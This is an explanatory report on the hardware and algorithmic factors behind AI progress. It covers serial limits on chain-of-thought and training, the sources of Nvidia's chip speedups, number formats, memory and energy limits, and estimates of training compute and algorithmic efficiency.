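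- If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, the transformer can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that serial computers solve in a similarly bounded number of steps.

*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that extra writing never stops helping. Even raising the allowance from n tokens to n^1.01 makes some new problems solvable. Both papers prove that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

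Running a network many times in sequence does not always let it solve problems that need many serial steps. Diffusion models, which many image generators use, start from noise and refine it over many steps. Liu and colleagues proved that if the underlying network is shallow and the size of the answer is fixed, a diffusion model can solve only problems that a shallow circuit could solve, even with unlimited refinement steps.

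*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested how much models rely on their written steps. The researchers trained small transformers to combine up to 128 rearrangements of five objects. The models were always right with a chain of thought, but accuracy fell to chance (1 in 60) when the researchers erased the chain before the answer. Erasing the chains of open reasoning models lowered accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME.

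The first experiment is more informative because theory predicts how well a model can do on its task without a chain of thought, which nobody knows for the mathematics problems. The large drop on those problems does not prove that they are serial, because a model trained to write out its reasoning may never have learned to solve them without doing so.

Comparisons that use the same total number of tokens give better evidence. In results that Liu and colleagues reproduce, one long chain of thought beat a majority vote among several shorter ones on four mathematics tests. The shorter chains can run at the same time, while the steps of the long chain must run in sequence.

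### Why generating text leaves chips idle

A long chain of thought takes time because a model generates text much less efficiently than it trains. A GPU running a model with 70 billion one-byte weights must read all of them for each new token. At the H100 speeds given in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024), the reading takes 21 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 0.07 milliseconds. The arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time, and the chip produces about 48 tokens a second. At that rate, a chain of 10,000 tokens takes three and a half minutes.

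Batching requests from about 300 users would keep all of the chip's otherwise idle units busy. In practice the gain is smaller, because the chip also has to read the stored results for earlier tokens in each conversation, and users cannot share those. Batching also does not speed up any one user's answer.

Speculative decoding speeds up token-by-token text generation. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them in one pass, which is possible because the draft already exists, just as the whole text exists during training. The program keeps the tokens before the first one the large model rejects, and the large model supplies the next token. With a suitable rule for accepting tokens, the output has the same distribution as text written by the large model alone.

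Suppose the small model drafts four tokens and each has an 80% chance of passing if the ones before it passed. Each pass of the large model then yields an average of 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + 0.41 = 3.36 tokens. If drafting four tokens takes a fifth as long as one large pass, text generation is 3.36/1.2 = 2.8 times as fast as with the large model alone. Like branch prediction in a CPU, the method saves time by guessing ahead and discards wrong guesses. It helps less when a large batch already keeps the arithmetic units busy.

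Companies can also divide the weights among several chips, so that each chip has less to read. But the layers still run in order, and the chips have to exchange results within each layer. Liu and colleagues therefore call for hardware with faster serial processing as well as more parallel units. They cite Cerebras's wafer-sized chip, which has very high bandwidth to its on-chip memory, as an example.

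### Spreading one training run over more chips

Training involves two serial chains. Each update to the weights depends on the one before, and within an update the layers run in order.

More chips can process a larger batch in each update, up to a point. The slopes calculated from a batch are an estimate of the slopes over all the training text, much as a poll is an estimate of public opinion. A larger sample makes the estimate more precise, but eventually it is precise enough. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula from earlier research:

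progress per update = maximum progress / (1 + B*/B)

Here B is the batch size and B* is the critical batch size. An update makes 9% of the maximum progress at a tenth of the critical size, 50% at the critical size, and 91% at ten times the critical size. The first tenfold increase in batch size therefore multiplies the progress per update by 5.5, and the second by only 1.8.

The critical batch size grows mainly with the amount of training text, as *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) also reports. *Power Lines* (2025) cites an estimate of 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens, where D is the total number of training tokens. By this estimate, training on a trillion tokens takes about 100,000 updates with batches of 10 million tokens, and training on ten trillion takes about 340,000 updates with batches of 30 million. So ten times as much text allows only about three times as much parallel work per update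 and needs more than three times as many updates in a row. The estimate comes from a model with only 302 million weights, although model size seemed to make little difference.

Training can take fewer updates if it starts with small batches and enlarges them, since the critical batch size rises as a model improves. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a billion weights this way. It did slightly better than the original version with 43% fewer updates.

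Layers must also run in order, which can leave chips idle. If eight groups of chips each hold an eighth of the layers and the batch moves through them in one piece, only one group works at a time. Cutting the batch into 32 pieces lets the groups work on different pieces at the same time and reduces their idle time from 88% to 18%. Newer schedules can remove the idle time altogether. But with smaller pieces, a chip does less arithmetic for each weight it reads, so it may have to wait for memory instead.

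Erdil and Schneider-Joseph combined these constraints in a simulation of a three-month training run.

| Size of the training run | Result in the simulation |
|---|---|
| About 10²⁸ FLOP | Chips start to lose time moving data |
| About 10³⁰ FLOP | Even with the best existing connections, communication delays start to slow the run |
| About 10³¹ FLOP | Delays make the run impossible |

At the last limit, adding chips no longer helps. It shortens the arithmetic in each layer, but every exchange between chips still takes some minimum time, and the exchanges must happen one after another. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that better connections could raise the limits at most 100-fold. Going further would require much larger batches, or networks with fewer, wider layers.

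Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, was 20 times below the first limit and 20,000 times below the last. If training computation keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest runs will reach the first limit around 2027 and the last around 2031. These dates are rough. The simulation uses a simplified network, and its mostly optimistic assumptions could make the dates too late. On the other hand, a company could raise the limits by training for longer than three months.

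The limits also depend on how fast the critical batch size grows. It triples when training computation grows 1,000-fold, according to one argument in the paper. The estimate in *Power Lines* implies fivefold growth instead, if the amount of text grows with the square root of computation. This faster growth would ease the limits somewhat but not remove them.

### Agents, CPUs and teams

AI agents have brought some of the serial work back to CPUs. An agent is a language model that uses tools. It might edit a program, compile it, run the tests and read the results before deciding what to do next. Compilers and tests have many branches and run on CPUs, and the agent often has to wait for them.

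Training agents also requires CPUs. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and learns from its scores, and CPUs have to run the code to score programming tasks. *CPUs are Back* (Wong and Patel, 2026) reports that leading AI companies were running short of CPUs for this work. At a Microsoft data centre built for OpenAI, a 48-megawatt building for CPUs and storage supports a 295-megawatt GPU cluster. Wong and Patel expect the CPU share to rise because GPUs are gaining efficiency faster than CPUs.

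Under Amdahl's law, CPU work limits the speedup from faster GPUs. Suppose one round of training takes 50 minutes on GPUs and then 10 on CPUs. Doubling the GPUs' speed cuts the round from 60 minutes to 35, rather than to 30, and raises the CPU share of the time from 17% to 29%. Much of the CPU demand is for more cores rather than faster ones, since thousands of attempts can run side by side. But a faster core helps an agent that is waiting for one long compilation.

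Companies can also run many agents as a team, which adds parallel work even though each agent still writes one token at a time. In *Model-Native Computing Architecture*, Lin, Pao and colleagues (2026) propose a version of Amdahl's law for agents, but describe it as a rough guide that nobody has properly tested.

Suppose a software project would take one agent 100 hours. Planning the project and putting the parts together take 15 of those hours and have to happen in order, while the other 85 can be split perfectly among agents. In the last column of the table, a lead agent also spends six minutes reading each team member's report, one at a time.

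| Agents | Hours without reports | Hours with reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 23.5 | 24.5 |
| 30 | 17.8 | 20.8 |
| 100 | 15.9 | 25.9 |
| 1,000 | 15.1 | 115.1 |

Even without reports, the team can never be more than 6.7 times as fast as one agent. When reports are included, the team is fastest with about 30 agents, and 1,000 agents take longer than one. Agents could avoid most of the delay from reports by summarising them in small groups and passing the summaries up, but this risks losing details.

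People can also be the serial step. According to a survey that Lin and colleagues cite, engineers used AI in about 60% of their work but could fully hand over only 0–20% of their tasks. If a person has to check everything the team produces, adding agents only increases the amount of work waiting to be checked.

Large teams of agents are most useful when many independent attempts are worth making and a computer can quickly check the results, as with a formal mathematical proof. If each of 100 agents independently has a 1% chance of solving a problem, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. Working in parallel, they take no longer than a single agent would, but if an attempt requires a week of dependent steps, they still need a week.

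## What has made AI chips faster since 2012

The peak speed of AI chips has risen faster since 2012 than that of ordinary processors did under Dennard scaling, but better transistors account for only a small part of the gain. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has twice broken down the sources of this gain. In 2023 he found that the peak speed of Nvidia's best chip for running trained networks had risen about 1,000-fold in ten years. Dally (2026), in *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, a lecture in Singapore, extended the comparison to 12 years and found a rise of about 5,000-fold.

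| Source of the gain | Ten years (2023 account) | Twelve years (2026 account) |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 32 |
| Larger instructions | 12.5 | About 13 |
| Better manufacturing | 2.5 | 3 |
| Skipping zeros | 2 | 2 |
| Two pieces of silicon per chip | – | 2 |
| All together | 1,000 | 5,000 |

The larger instructions are matrix instructions, which spread the energy overhead of one instruction over many operations. Dally did not give a figure for them in 2026, so the factor of 13 comes from dividing 5,000 by the other factors.

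### The same chips at one number format

The 5,000-fold figure compares the 2012 K20X's speed at multiplying 32-bit numbers with the speed of Blackwell, Nvidia's 2024 generation, at multiplying 4-bit numbers. The Blackwell figure also counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips. The next table shows these headline speeds beside the same chips' speeds at 16 bits with no zeros skipped. Speeds are in trillions of operations a second.

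| Year | Chip | Headline speed | What the headline counts | Speed at 16 bits | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | K20X | 3.94 | 32-bit | 3.94 | 235 W |
| 2016 | P100 | 21.2 | 16-bit | 21.2 | 300 W |
| 2017 | V100 | 125 | 16-bit, matrix units | 125 | 300 W |
| 2020 | A100 | 1,248 | 8-bit, zeros skipped | 312 | 400 W |
| 2022 | H100 | 4,000 | 8-bit, zeros skipped | 1,000 | 700 W |
| 2024 | Blackwell | About 20,000 | 4-bit, zeros skipped | About 2,300 | About 1,000 W |

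Most of the speeds, including the A100's from slides for an ACM talk, come from Dally. The power figures are Nvidia's ratings. The K20X had no faster mode for 16-bit numbers, so it handled them at its 32-bit speed. Blackwell's 16-bit speed is an estimate based on Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, which reports that the B200, a Blackwell chip, does roughly three times as much computation per watt as the A100.

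At 16 bits, the gain over 12 years is about 600-fold instead of 5,000-fold. In the eight years after the P100, which had a fast 16-bit mode, 16-bit speed rose about 110-fold, while the headline speed rose more than 900-fold.

Most of that 600-fold gain depends on matrix units, which help only with matrix multiplication. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* reports growth of 36% a year in 16-bit arithmetic and a similar trend at 32 bits. It counts matrix units and special number formats as additional gains. At 36% a year, speed rises about 40-fold in 12 years. For example, the V100's headline speed was 32 times the K20X's, but its ordinary 32-bit units were only about four times as fast.

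Dally's breakdown also attributes more of the speedup to shorter number formats than the chips' speeds support. He reasons that halving the length of a number cuts the energy of a multiplication about fourfold, because every bit of one number has to be multiplied by every bit of the other. But the H100 is only twice as fast at 8 bits (2,000 trillion operations a second) as at 16 bits (1,000 trillion). If each halving doubles the speed, going from 32 bits to 4 accounts for a factor of 8, compared with the 32 in his account. The rise in power from 235 watts to about 1,000, which he left out, probably explains part of the difference.

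Dally's account credits design over manufacturing, which suits Nvidia because it designs chips and pays other companies to make them. But he has a good reason for his low manufacturing figure. Process names fell from 28 to 4 nanometres, a factor of seven, while the spacing of the metal wires shrank by a factor of a little less than three. He measures the manufacturing gain by performance per watt, which leaves out the additional transistors that fit on a chip. The K20X had about 7 billion transistors and Blackwell has 208 billion, and the matrix units could not have grown so large without that increase. Rahman lists rising transistor counts among the main causes, along with designs specialised for AI.

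### How four bits can be enough

A floating-point number, the usual format for numbers with a fractional part, has a sign, an exponent that sets its rough size, and digits that make it more precise. The 32-bit format (FP32) uses 8 bits for the exponent and 23 for the digits, while the 16-bit format (FP16) uses 5 and 10. The 4-bit format in Blackwell uses 2 and 1, so it can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives.

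A network could not run well on those values alone, so Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, stores an 8-bit scale factor for every 16 numbers and multiplies each of them by it. One group can then cover weights up to 0.03 and the next weights up to 0.6. The scale factor adds half a bit per number, so each 4-bit number takes up 4.5 bits.

Limiting the range of a layer's weights also makes four-bit numbers more accurate. If the weights run from −0.8 to 0.8, the sixteen values that four bits can represent are about 0.107 apart when spaced evenly. If nearly all the weights lie between −0.2 and 0.2, the program can round anything outside that range to the nearer limit and space the values only 0.027 apart. The few large weights are then badly wrong, but the rest are four times as precise, as they would be with two extra bits. Dally says that choosing the cut-off well makes four bits almost as accurate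 as six.

Epoch AI sees little or no room for number formats shorter than four bits. Dally expects chips to go well below that, and points out that a good code can store a symbol in less than one bit on average. Such a code would reduce the data a chip has to move, but it may not speed up the arithmetic, because the chip still has to decode the numbers before multiplying them. Formats have already halved three times, from 32 bits to 4, and even if networks work at one bit, only two halvings remain.

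Most of the accelerators covered in *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (2025) still run trained networks fastest in 8-bit or 16-bit formats, rather than 4-bit ones.

Designers could also use a logarithmic format, which stores each number as only an exponent, so the chip multiplies two numbers by adding their exponents. In Dally's 4-bit examples, the largest rounding error is 9% with logarithms, 13% with floating point and 33% with whole numbers. But adding logarithmic numbers requires a conversion, and floating point is nearly as accurate, so the logarithmic format has had little commercial success.

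### Which gains can happen again

Making instructions larger can save little more energy. The energy overhead of an instruction, once about 20 times the energy of the arithmetic, is down to about 11% on the GPUs Nvidia now sells, according to Dally. Removing all of it would allow about 12% more arithmetic for the same energy.

Skipping zeros could make chips faster still, if networks work well with many of their weights set to zero. After training, a program prunes the network by setting the two smallest weights in every group of four to zero, then trains it a little longer so the remaining weights compensate. The chip stores the other two weights and their positions, which it uses to select the matching inputs. It does two multiplications, but its headline speed counts four. Dally spent four or five years trying to exploit zeros in irregular positions before this fixed pattern worked. Keeping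 one weight in four would double the headline speed again, though neither pattern speeds up an unpruned network.

The factor of two came from adding a second piece of silicon, or die, not from improving the design. Each of Blackwell's two dies is as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and Dally admits that calling the pair one GPU was a bit of a cheat. Nvidia can add a third and a fourth, but each adds to the cost and the heat.

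If 2-bit arithmetic doubled the speed, a one-in-four pattern doubled it again, and the instruction overhead disappeared, a chip would be about 4.5 times as fast, before any gain from manufacturing, more silicon or more power. Dally still sees room for "a bunch of doublings", though he agrees that the easy ones are gone.

Software can speed up a chip after its release. On a standard set of training tests, better programs alone made the A100 up to 2.5 times as fast over two and a half years, according to the 2023 slides. The H100 started at up to 6.7 times the A100's original speed, so existing software can account for no more than about half of its advantage. Six months of tuning then multiplied its speed by 2.5 to 3. These gains do not raise peak speed, and they cannot continue indefinitely, because once a program uses every unit all the time, tuning cannot make it faster.

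### Whether Moore's law is over

Dally called Moore's law "largely dead" in 2026. NVIDIA's account of the 2023 talk, *Heeding Huang's Law*, contrasts the 2.5-fold gain from manufacturing with the doubling of performance every two years that Moore's law supposedly delivered in earlier decades. But Epoch AI lists higher transistor density, which it describes as Moore's law, among the most important recent advances in AI chips.

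Nvidia and Epoch AI disagree about Moore's law mostly because they define it differently. Nvidia means speed and efficiency, while Epoch AI means the number of transistors that fit in a given area. The number of transistors per chip rose 29-fold from the K20X to Blackwell, doubling about every two and a half years, or about every three years if only one of Blackwell's dies is counted. So Moore's law has slowed but not stopped for Nvidia's largest chips, as it has for the conventional processors in Koomey's chart.

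### Power and heat

Between the V100 of 2017 and Blackwell, 16-bit speed rose about 18-fold. Power per chip more than tripled, and the remaining factor of 5.5 came from doing more operations per unit of energy. Efficiency has improved by about 28% a year since the first matrix units.

In 2011, the National Research Council regarded 130 watts as the limit for air cooling. Blackwell's 1,000 watts is nearly eight times that. The rest of the machine also produces heat. A server with eight H100s uses 11.3 kilowatts, and the GPUs account for only 5.6 kilowatts of that.

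Chips connected by fast electrical links also have to be close together, which makes them harder to cool. Nvidia's NVL72 cabinet contains 72 Blackwell GPUs, which together produce about 72 kilowatts of heat. Each link carries 200 gigabits a second, and at that speed the signal becomes too weak to read over longer cables, so Nvidia packs the GPUs close together and cools them with liquid.

### Memory

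From the G80 of 2006 to the H100, peak arithmetic speed rose about 2,900-fold, but memory bandwidth rose only about 40-fold. Using two-byte numbers instead of four-byte ones narrows this gap by a factor of two, because each number takes half as much bandwidth to move.

Memory bandwidth has recently kept up better with computing speed. Nvidia's specifications list about 8 trillion bytes a second for Blackwell (Dally said 10 trillion in the lecture), compared with 3.4 trillion for the H100. This increase of about 2.4 times is similar to the growth in 16-bit speed. Blackwell gets its bandwidth from eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which sit right beside the processor. Epoch AI describes this memory as the most expensive component of an AI chip, and as perhaps the tightest constraint on production in late 2025.

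Designers could avoid some of the traffic to and from off-chip memory by keeping more data on the processor chip, but the memory cells there have almost stopped shrinking. A cell takes up 0.021 square micrometres in both TSMC's 5-nanometre process and N3E, a widely used version of its 3-nanometre process. Adding on-chip memory therefore leaves less room for arithmetic circuits.

Moving data farther across a chip also takes more energy. In Dally's figures for an older manufacturing process, reading 32 bits from a large memory spread across the chip takes 50 picojoules, ten times as much as reading them from a small memory next to the arithmetic units.

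Memory matters most when a model writes text. Batching many users' requests raises the total output but slows each user's response. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports tests of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin system from November 2026. With 1,536 requests at once, the system produced 48,929 tokens a second, or 32 for each request. With five requests, it produced 804 tokens a second, or 161 for each. Dally wants future chips to give a single user 2,500 to 5,000 tokens a second, ten to twenty times Blackwell's rate, and says this will take much more effective bandwidth and shorter delays between chips.

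Peak arithmetic speed can understate progress as well as exaggerate it. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips using an index that covers memory and communication as well as arithmetic. According to Nexithon Technologies, the GB300, a later Blackwell chip, has about 25 times the H100's capacity for running AI agents on this index, although its 8-bit arithmetic is only 2.5 times as fast. Part of the gain comes from connecting 72 GPUs instead of eight, which nearly doubles the capacity of each. The capacity figures are estimates from a model of the workload, so they depend on the kind of work the agents do.

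Storage can matter as much as the chip. The companies WEKA and Nebius replayed recorded coding sessions on a server with eight GPUs. The GPUs' memory was too small to keep the results already computed for earlier text in every session, so 60% of the input processing was repeated work. Adding shared storage for those results raised output 3.7-fold on the same GPUs. WEKA sells storage, so it had reason to choose a workload that needs a lot of it.

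### The energy floor

The energy efficiency of chips made from ordinary transistors has a limit. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates it by adding up the minimum energy per operation for switching transistors, charging the wires between them and leakage. The central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of chips at the time.

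Without skipping zeros, Blackwell does about 10¹⁶ 4-bit operations a second at 1,000 watts, or 10¹³ per joule. This leaves a gap of about 470-fold, which is larger than the reported gap even though Blackwell is a newer chip. The reported figure fits an H100 whose 16-bit efficiency is multiplied by 16 to convert it to 4 bits. That conversion assumes that energy per operation falls with the square of a number's length, but real chips have saved less than that.

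If efficiency improves by 40% a year, chips will close the 470-fold gap in about 18 years, in the early 2040s. At 28% a year, they will take 25 years. Progress would probably slow well before then, because designers would have to approach the minimum in switching, wiring and leakage all at once.

Dally reports that the Nvidia test chip that ran BERT on 4-bit numbers can perform 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, nearly ten times Blackwell's figure and about a fiftieth of the estimated limit. The chip reached this efficiency at 0.46 volts, the bottom of its range, where its clock is slow. It also covers only 0.15 square millimetres and has none of the large memory or long connections that a GPU needs.

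Making arithmetic more energy-efficient will not close the gap by itself, because arithmetic uses 47% of the energy in Dally's breakdown of a research accelerator. Most of the rest goes into memory and moving data.

### Current rates of improvement

Published growth rates for AI chips vary widely because they measure different things. All the rates in the table come from Epoch AI, which also published Rahman's analysis. The last column shows the total growth if each rate held for ten years.

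| Measure | Growth per year | Ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second, before matrix units and shorter formats | About 20% | 6-fold |
| 16-bit operations per second (Rahman) | 36% | 22-fold |
| Speed per chip since 2015 | About 60% | 110-fold |
| Energy efficiency of leading chips | About 40% | 29-fold |
| Price-performance since the early 2010s | About 32% | 16-fold |
| Price-performance since 2023 | 49% | 54-fold |

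The estimate that energy efficiency grows 40% a year may be too high for recent chips. Epoch AI's overview gives both that rate and a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would mean growth of only 29% a year. At 40% a year, efficiency doubles in about two years, which is the doubling time Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives. The threefold gain from the A100 to the B200 took four years, or 32% a year.

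Epoch AI's latest price-performance figure avoids the problem with Dally's headline numbers by multiplying each chip's peak speed by the length of the numbers it works on. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long therefore gets the same score. Epoch AI then divides the total for all chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid, adjusted for inflation. The 90% interval for growth in price-performance is 36% to 66% a year.

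Within that period, price-performance grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell. The average rate for the period is similar to the rate since 2016. The GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and is about 200 times as fast on this measure, so it gives 37 times as much computation per dollar, an increase of about 49% a year over nine years.

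Part of the price of an Nvidia chip is Nvidia's profit. Google's TPU v6e offers 2.5 times as much computation per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, but Epoch AI prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the GB300's price includes Nvidia's margin. If competition reduced that margin, buyers could get more computation per dollar from the same chips.

The energy efficiency and price-performance of AI chips have improved at about the same rate, according to Epoch AI, so the power needed to run a dollar's worth of chips has stayed roughly flat. A company that spends ten times as much on chips needs about ten times as much power to run them.

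## What hardware trends can and cannot say about AI progress

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that steady improvement in computers would lead to machines more intelligent than people. One chart in the book plots microprocessor clock speeds up to 2016. According to *Microprocessor Clock Speed*, a source note on the book's website, the figures from 2001 onwards come from the 2002 update of the chip industry's official roadmap.

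The table compares the clock frequencies in the roadmap's 2001 edition, which Kahng (2002) reproduces in *ITRS-2001 Overview*, with those of fast Intel desktop processors.

| Year | Roadmap | Intel desktop processor |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 2.3 GHz | 3.1 GHz |
| 2004 | 4.0 GHz | 3.8 GHz |
| 2010 | 11.5 GHz | 3.8 GHz |
| 2016 | 28.8 GHz | About 4.2 GHz |

Intel's clock speeds were ahead of the roadmap in 2002 and almost exactly on it in 2004. That autumn, Intel gave up on its 4-gigahertz Pentium 4. Forecasters had little reason to distrust the roadmap in its first three years, but by 2016 its clock-speed figure was about seven times too high.

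Other parts of the roadmap gave better reasons for doubt. Under its assumptions, the fastest transistors of 2016 would have a threshold voltage of 3 millivolts and leak 10 microamperes per micrometre of width. A hundred million of them, each 1 micrometre wide and switched off, would leak 1,000 amperes. At the planned supply voltage of 0.4 volts, this leakage would produce 400 watts of heat, about three times what the National Research Council considered the limit for air cooling.

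Kahng, who chaired the roadmap's design group, warned in 2002 that clock frequency could not keep doubling with each generation, and that power management would have to improve 25-fold by 2016. The roadmap listed requirements for the industry, including some that nobody knew how to meet. Kurzweil charted these requirements as a forecast. Kahng's slides also show an older scenario in which designers add nothing to the gains from smaller transistors. In that scenario, clock frequency works out to about 6 gigahertz in 2016, much closer to what happened.

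Kurzweil's chart of the cost of a transistor cycle used the same clock forecast, according to *Microprocessor Cost per Transistor Cycle*, so it had the same error. But the book relied more on calculations per dollar, which kept improving. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2026) tracks a version of this measure for GPUs, adjusted for inflation. For a rough comparison, Nvidia's top gaming card of 2004 cost $499 and peaked at about 108 billion FLOP/s. The GTX 1080 of 2016 cost $599 and peaked at 8.9 trillion, or nearly 70 times as much arithmetic per dollar. Clock frequency barely changed over those 12 years.

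A reader in 2016 could therefore have concluded that growth in computing had ended or that it was on course, depending on which chart they read. The chart of clock speeds was the better guide for someone with a serial program.

### Accounting for training computation

Hardware affects AI progress largely through the amount of computation that goes into training. For a single training run:

training computation = hardware cost × price-performance × share of peak speed achieved × time

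Price-performance here means peak FLOP/s per dollar. At $26,000 each, Epoch AI's estimate of the 2025 price, $1 billion buys about 38,500 H100s, not counting servers, buildings and electricity. Each chip has a peak of 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second. If the chips run at 40% of that peak for 100 days, they do about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly a quarter of what it took to train Grok 4.

The company still owns the chips afterwards. If they last four years, the run has used up about 7% of their life, so its share of the cost is $68 million. When accountants charge a run only for its share, the formula becomes:

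training computation = spending × price-performance × share of peak speed achieved × lifetime of the chips

Training time drops out, because using half as many chips for twice as long costs the same.

The factors multiply, so logarithms are a convenient way to divide the growth between them. If computation grows 4.5-fold a year and price-performance 1.4-fold, hardware accounts for log 1.4 / log 4.5, or about 22% of the growth. Over ten years at those rates, computation would grow 3.4 million-fold. Better price-performance would contribute a factor of 29, and everything else a factor of about 118,000.

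Epoch AI reports that the cost of training frontier models grows 3.5-fold a year. In a sample of 22 models, it also found that the share of peak chip speed achieved rose about 1.1-fold a year. The table combines these rates with two of Epoch AI's price-performance figures, on the assumption that chip lifetime stays the same.

| Growth per year | With price-performance since the early 2010s | With price-performance since 2023 |
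|---|---|---|
| Spending | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Price-performance | 1.32 | 1.49 |
| Share of peak speed achieved | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Product | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| Price-performance as a share of the growth | 17% | 23% |

Both products are close to the fivefold growth that Epoch AI measures directly, though the rates cover different periods. The agreement is also weak evidence because researchers often estimate a run's cost from its computation and the price of the hardware.

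The share of a chip's peak speed that a program reaches is the least reliable factor. A program that does 400 trillion 16-bit operations a second on an H100 reaches 40% of the chip's 16-bit peak but only 10% of its headline speed, which counts 8-bit operations and includes multiplications by zero that the chip skips. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, proposes measuring work per unit of energy instead, because manufacturers' peak figures depend on many assumptions.

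Epoch AI has also divided the growth by physical source, into more chips, faster chips and longer training. It attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training, and expects slower growth after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. The breakdown in dollars doesn't list longer training separately, because it counts the extra months of chip use as spending. Hardware improvements account for a larger share in the physical breakdown, because it ignores the rising price of each chip. Speed per chip grows about 60% a year, which would explain 31% of 4.5-fold growth instead of 22%.

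We can use these rates to forecast how much growth in computation would slow if budgets stopped growing. If spending kept growing 3.5-fold a year, the cost of a training run would rise from $1 billion to $525 billion in five years, so spending growth must slow at some point. With flat budgets and price-performance growing 49% a year, computation would take four years to grow as much as it now grows in one.

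### From computation to performance

Knowing how much computation a model will get does not reveal how good it will be. Scaling laws fill part of the gap by relating training computation, C, to a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text:

loss = E + K × C^(−κ)

E is the loss that remains however much computation goes into training, K is a constant, and the exponent κ determines how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks as computation increases. This κ is unrelated to the scaling factor κ in Dennard's rules. Halving the part of the loss above E requires 2^(1/κ) times as much computation.

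Small differences in κ matter a lot. Lu uses 0.063 in an example. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measures 0.093 for small transformers and cites 0.154 from a 2022 DeepMind study.

| κ | Computation needed to halve the reducible loss | Years if computation grows fivefold a year | Years if it grows 1.49-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.063 | 60,000 times | 6.8 | 28 |
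| 0.093 | 1,700 times | 4.6 | 19 |
| 0.154 | 90 times | 2.8 | 11 |

The exponents differ partly because the studies used different training text and divided it into tokens differently. All three imply that hardware improvements without larger budgets or better methods would reduce the loss slowly.

Loss is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do. Since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced models that write out their reasoning, the best score on Epoch AI's index of capabilities has risen 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason this way. Epoch AI fits a single fivefold trend to training computation from 2020 onwards, so a forecast from that trend would have missed the acceleration. Training totals also leave out the extra computation that reasoning models use when they answer questions.

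### Algorithmic efficiency

Better methods can reach the same performance with less computation. If a new method using a tenth of the computation reaches the same loss as an old one, algorithmic efficiency has improved tenfold.

The most widely cited estimate for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which analysed more than 200 models published between 2012 and 2023. It estimates that the computation needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold gain each year. The 95% interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar range of two- to sixfold a year. For image recognition, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a halving time of nine months.

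Other researchers compare models by benchmark scores instead of loss. To check its statistical estimates, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for newer models that match an older one's capabilities with less computation. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a benchmark-based estimate of about sixfold a year, but uses a more cautious threefold in its own forecast. It multiplies that by growth factors of 1.5 and 2.5 for the other inputs and rounds the result down to tenfold a year.

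This multiplication assumes that a better method saves the same fraction of computation in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested the assumption by taking a small modern transformer and replacing its improvements with older versions, one at a time. Most replacements made less than a twofold difference. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from switching from an older recurrent network to a transformer, gave a 21.7-fold gain, but all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold gain.

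Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs, the usual recurrent networks before 2017, in a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The transformer's loss falls faster as computation grows, so its advantage widens with scale. They extrapolated these trends to the scale of 2023 training runs.

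| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7 | 16% |
| Other improvements | 2.6 | 12% |
| Together | About 3,360 | 100% |

Eighty-eight percent of the explained gain depends on scale. The total explained gain is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain in the 2024 study. Better training data, which was not tested, may explain some of the difference.

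The measured rate of progress therefore depends on which older design is the baseline. Suppose a company makes no new discoveries but each year trains a larger version of the same design, a transformer that uses only part of its network for each token. Its efficiency advantage over an LSTM appears to grow 63% a year, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at about twofold.

For small training runs, hardware may have improved more than algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues estimate an algorithmic gain of perhaps 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP, compared with 32-fold from ten years of Moore's law.

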